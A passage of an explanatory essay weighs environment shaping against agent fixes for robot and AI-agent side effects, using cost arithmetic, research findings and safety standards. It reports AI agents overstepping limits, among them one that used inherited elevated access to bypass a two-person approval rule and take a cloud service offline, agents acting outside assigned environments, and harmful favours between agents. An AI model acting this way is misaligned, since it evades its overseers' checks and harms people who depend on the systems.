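Information about a hazard also doesn't ensure that the robot avoids it. In tests described in *RedVLA* (2026), a robot told to put a moka pot on the stove lit the burner and placed a flammable book on it. Another, told to open the middle drawer of a unit, was blocked by the open bottom drawer and kept pushing with more than 100 newtons of force. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that success on benchmarks doesn't match safety in homes.

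These results weaken the premise but don't overturn it. Robots with no data about the rug are becoming less common, but a robot may still not treat a dirty rug as something to avoid, and a person can close the bottom drawer without waiting for robots to improve. The original argument still applies fully to older machines with simple maps.

### Users can change a room but not a model

Most owners can move a rug but can't edit a robot's reward function. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* points out that if the user isn't also the builder, changing the model means suspending the robot and returning it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then has to re-test it.

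Agents can now often be changed by a software update instead of a trip to the factory, and some accept corrections while they work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which harm a team that isn't present. Without intervention, the rate of harmful favours was 43.9%. It fell to 25.5% when, after an error, an automatic check listed the files edited in the last round, and to 20.7% when the check identified the exact code responsible. The overall rate of favours rose from 77.5% to 82.5% and 87% respectively, so the agents hadn't become safer by refusing to help. A penalty for harmful favours also made cooperation safer, but partly because the agents cooperated less.

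Feedback of this kind reaches the agent while it works, so nobody has to issue a new model. That is the clearest recent evidence against the premise, at least for software agents. It also complicates the comparison, because the check is added to the agents' surroundings but changes how the agents behave. The remaining 20.7% is high for a user who wants the damage to stop, whereas a sheet that stays in place protects the rug on every run.

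A changed room also needs a test, because the manufacturer tested the robot on ordinary floors and may never have tested it on a loose plastic sheet. But a sheet that jams the wheels stops only one robot, while a faulty update can affect every home that installs it.

### The user can see the side effect

A dirty rug is easy to notice, and its owner can usually work out what happened, but other damage occurs while nobody is watching. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues includes the example of a robot vacuum in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house before the owner saw it.

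Software damage can be harder to spot. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that fixes a programming bug but also removes an unrelated function. The user asked about the bug and may never check the function. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 reported incidents involving AI agents and finds that what people could see, stop or undo depended heavily on how much work the agent did between the points where a person was involved. When agents worked more independently, some incidents harmed people who had never used the agent and so had no chance to notice its mistakes in advance.

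An AI model could watch on the user's behalf. In *HomeSafe-Bench*, models must give a warning at the exact moment danger begins and grade the risk on four levels by the possible injury or damage. Sikes and colleagues' method instead replaces the user's judgement with a model of what the user expects. Either approach could help a busy owner, but the owner would still have to mention an unusual rug they care about.

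Side effects that are hard to see are a problem for feedback as well as shaping, because a person can't disapprove of an effect they haven't noticed. Methods that work before anyone has noticed the damage, such as impact penalties and more thorough testing by the manufacturer, are better suited to these cases. Shaping and feedback are both poor choices for slow or distant effects, such as a recommendation system's effect on people's health.

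### The agent repeats one task

A modest modification becomes worth its cost when the agent repeats the task enough times. Suppose a side effect does damage worth 0.5 per run, and a sheet covering the whole rug costs 2.4, as in the earlier example. Without the sheet, four runs cause damage worth 2.0 and five cause damage worth 2.5, so the sheet is worth its cost from the fifth run. After 100 runs, the user is 47.6 better off. In general, a modification that costs C and prevents damage worth r per run is worthwhile once the number of runs exceeds C/r.

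The sheet has to last, though. If it slips or tears and the user has to replace it after every fourth run, each sheet costs 2.4 and prevents only 2.0 worth of damage, so the loss grows with more runs. If the robot is on loan for three runs, even a durable sheet isn't worth buying.

General-purpose robots also challenge this premise. A robot that carries boxes today and laundry tomorrow may take a different route each time, so a narrow sheet along today's route may not protect the rug tomorrow. Covering the whole rug protects it whichever route the robot takes, which is one reason to choose robust shaping when the robot's work varies. The user still has to know what needs protecting, and with enough different tasks, the list could grow to include most of the house. At that point, it would be easier to have a robot that avoids dirtying things.

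### The change harms no other task, agent or person

A fence that keeps a delivery robot off the rug may also keep a robot vacuum from cleaning it, or block someone's way to the balcony. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that even a temporary modification can get in the way when agents with different tasks share a room, but their algorithm does not account for this.

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* assumes that a modification doesn't create a new coordination problem between agents. The algorithm does detect when a modification makes existing coordination harder. If a modification sends two robots through the same narrow gap, for instance, the delay counts against each robot's slack. But people and unrelated machines have no slack in the model, so the algorithm would accept a fence that got in the way of all of them.

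*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) offers a planning method for filling this gap. It defines side effects by what they prevent other agents from doing. A plan has a "goal side effect" if another agent could have reached a goal before the plan but can't afterwards. It has a "policy side effect" if the other agent can no longer reach the goal in the way it intended, even if a different way remains. In the paper's example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and animals can't cross the oily squares. If the truck drives straight there, a beaver and a raccoon are cut off from three possible goals. If it cleans up some of the oil as it goes, they lose only one, although the raccoon has to take a different path to its fountain.

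Klassen and colleagues apply these definitions to the acting agent's plans, but a designer could apply them to modifications. For each goal that a fence would put out of reach, the designer would subtract a weight from the fence's utility. In the rug example, the fence has a utility of 13.8 and the sheet 12.6. If the fence would keep someone from reaching the balcony and the designer gives that goal a weight of 2, the fence's utility falls to 11.8 and the sheet becomes the better choice.

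Changes to the agent can fail the same test. A robot that learns to avoid the rug may start using a corridor where it bothers someone else. Any good remedy must therefore pass the test, but this is harder for shaping because a fence affects everyone in the room, not just the robot as a new rule would.

### Many agents in one place, or one agent in many places

Suppose a manufacturer could stop its robots from dirtying rugs with a single update that costs a hypothetical 10,000, in the same units as the 2.4 for a sheet. Sheets for 4,166 homes would cost 9,998.40, and sheets for 4,167 would cost 10,000.80. If the update works, it is cheaper than sheets for 4,167 or more homes.

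If the update works in only 80% of homes, the rest still need sheets, and the update becomes cheaper at 5,209 homes. That count includes only homes with a problem. If one buyer in ten has a rug on the robot's route, the manufacturer needs to have sold about 42,000 robots before a fully effective update is cheaper than the sheets. An update that teaches the robot a detour also slows every delivery it affects, while a sheet does not.

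More generally, the cost of shaping grows with the number of places, while the cost of updating grows with the number of models. Imagine an office building in which robots of 20 makes deliver parcels across one carpet. Updating them at 10,000 per make would cost 200,000 and require 20 companies to cooperate. A permanent floor covering would cost the building's owner only 2,400, even at a thousand times the price of a sheet. Similarly, when a road authority fills a pothole, the repair helps cars of every make.

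Shaping therefore makes more sense when many agents share one environment than when the same agent is used in many, where an update is the better fit. Household robots are mostly used in the second way, which weakens the case for shaping in its standard example, a robot in somebody's home. Shaping still makes sense there when the problem is rare or depends on an unusual room, or when the update hasn't arrived yet.

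### Who should pay

The cheapest remedy overall may not be the cheapest for the party that chooses it. If 100,000 homes each need a sheet, the sheets cost 240,000 in total, while the update costs 10,000. But if the owners buy the sheets, the manufacturer saves 10,000 by skipping the update. Each owner pays only 2.4 and so has little reason to complain.

In the 2021 survey, about half of the respondents were willing to install a sheet and pay $10 for it. That shows what people might accept, but not what they ought to pay. A fairer arrangement would make the manufacturer supply sheets free when the damage results from normal use and the manufacturer could have foreseen it. The manufacturer would then have a reason to choose the update as soon as it cost less than the sheets. But some people would order sheets they don't need, which would raise the robot's price for everybody.

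When the problem comes from something unusual about the home, such as an antique carpet in a corridor, it is more reasonable for the owner to pay. The manufacturer couldn't have known about the carpet, and the owner can decide how much protection it deserves.

Public spaces are more difficult because the people who pay may not own a robot. Everyone who uses a road benefits from a filled pothole, so it is easy to justify paying for the repair with taxes. Barcodes on traffic signs help only the vehicles that can read them, which is a good reason to charge the makers or owners of those vehicles. A pedestrian splashed by a self-driving car gets nothing from the journey and shouldn't have to pay for the remedy.

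### Safety-critical side effects

Because shaping puts the task first, it is not a substitute for redesigning the agent when side effects are safety-critical. In those cases, according to the survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues, engineers typically redesign the agent's model and evaluate it extensively before redeploying it.

Changing the surroundings is nonetheless a standard part of machine safety. Under the international standard ISO 12100, machinery designers first remove or reduce hazards through the design itself, then add guards and other protective measures for the remaining risks, and finally inform users about any risks that are left. The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, requires manufacturers to follow the same order, although other laws cover most electrical household appliances.

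A fence around an industrial robot belongs to the second step, so the rules allow barriers but rank safer design above them. Environment shaping by users, such as laying a sheet or clearing the floor when the instructions say to, belongs to the last step. That is acceptable when the side effect is a dirty rug, but not when the robot sets books on fire. Moving the books away from the stove is still a sensible precaution, but the manufacturer has to fix the robot.

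### Agents that don't stay within their surroundings

For a software agent, shaping often means limiting what the agent can reach. In 2026, several AI developers reported that their agents had acted outside the environments assigned to them. These reports undermine the shaping model's assumption that the actor plans only within the configuration it receives. A box-pushing robot plans only with the routes on its map, but a capable software agent may find routes that the designer never listed.

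Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which Kiro, an Amazon agent assigned to fix a bug, had inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Narrower access would have been a form of shaping, and probably a good one. The approval rule was also part of the agent's surroundings, but it failed because the agent could get around it. Such a restriction works only if the agent can't bypass it, so the designer has to test the restriction as well as watch what the agent usually does.

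### Choosing a remedy and combining them

Shaping is the better remedy when the side effect is visible and tolerable, the user controls the place, and a cheap, lasting modification doesn't affect other people. The case for it is stronger if the side effect is unavoidable or many different agents share the space. Changing the agent is better when the same problem occurs in thousands of places, when the agent's tasks keep changing, or when nobody there can see the damage or do anything about it. If the side effect could injure someone, fixing the agent comes first, even if shaping would be cheaper.

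Designers can often change both the environment and the agent. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) points out that the possible design changes may include changes to the robot itself. A designer could therefore compare the utilities of a sheet, a software setting and a combination of the two. Saisubramanian and colleagues plan to develop ways of switching automatically between feedback and shaping, depending on the agent's abilities, the type of side effect and the kind of help the person prefers to give.

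An owner can also use both remedies, each for a different side effect. In a home with a vase in one room and wall-to-wall carpet in another, the robot could learn from feedback to keep away from the vase, while the owner covers the strip of carpet the robot has to cross. The owner should then choose a modification that still works if the robot changes route, because learning from feedback may alter its path.

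Combining them also makes sense because a user can lay a sheet today, while an update may take months to write and test. If each run causes 0.5 in damage, a sheet that costs 2.4 is worth buying when the robot will make at least five more runs before the update arrives. If the update works, the user can then remove the sheet.
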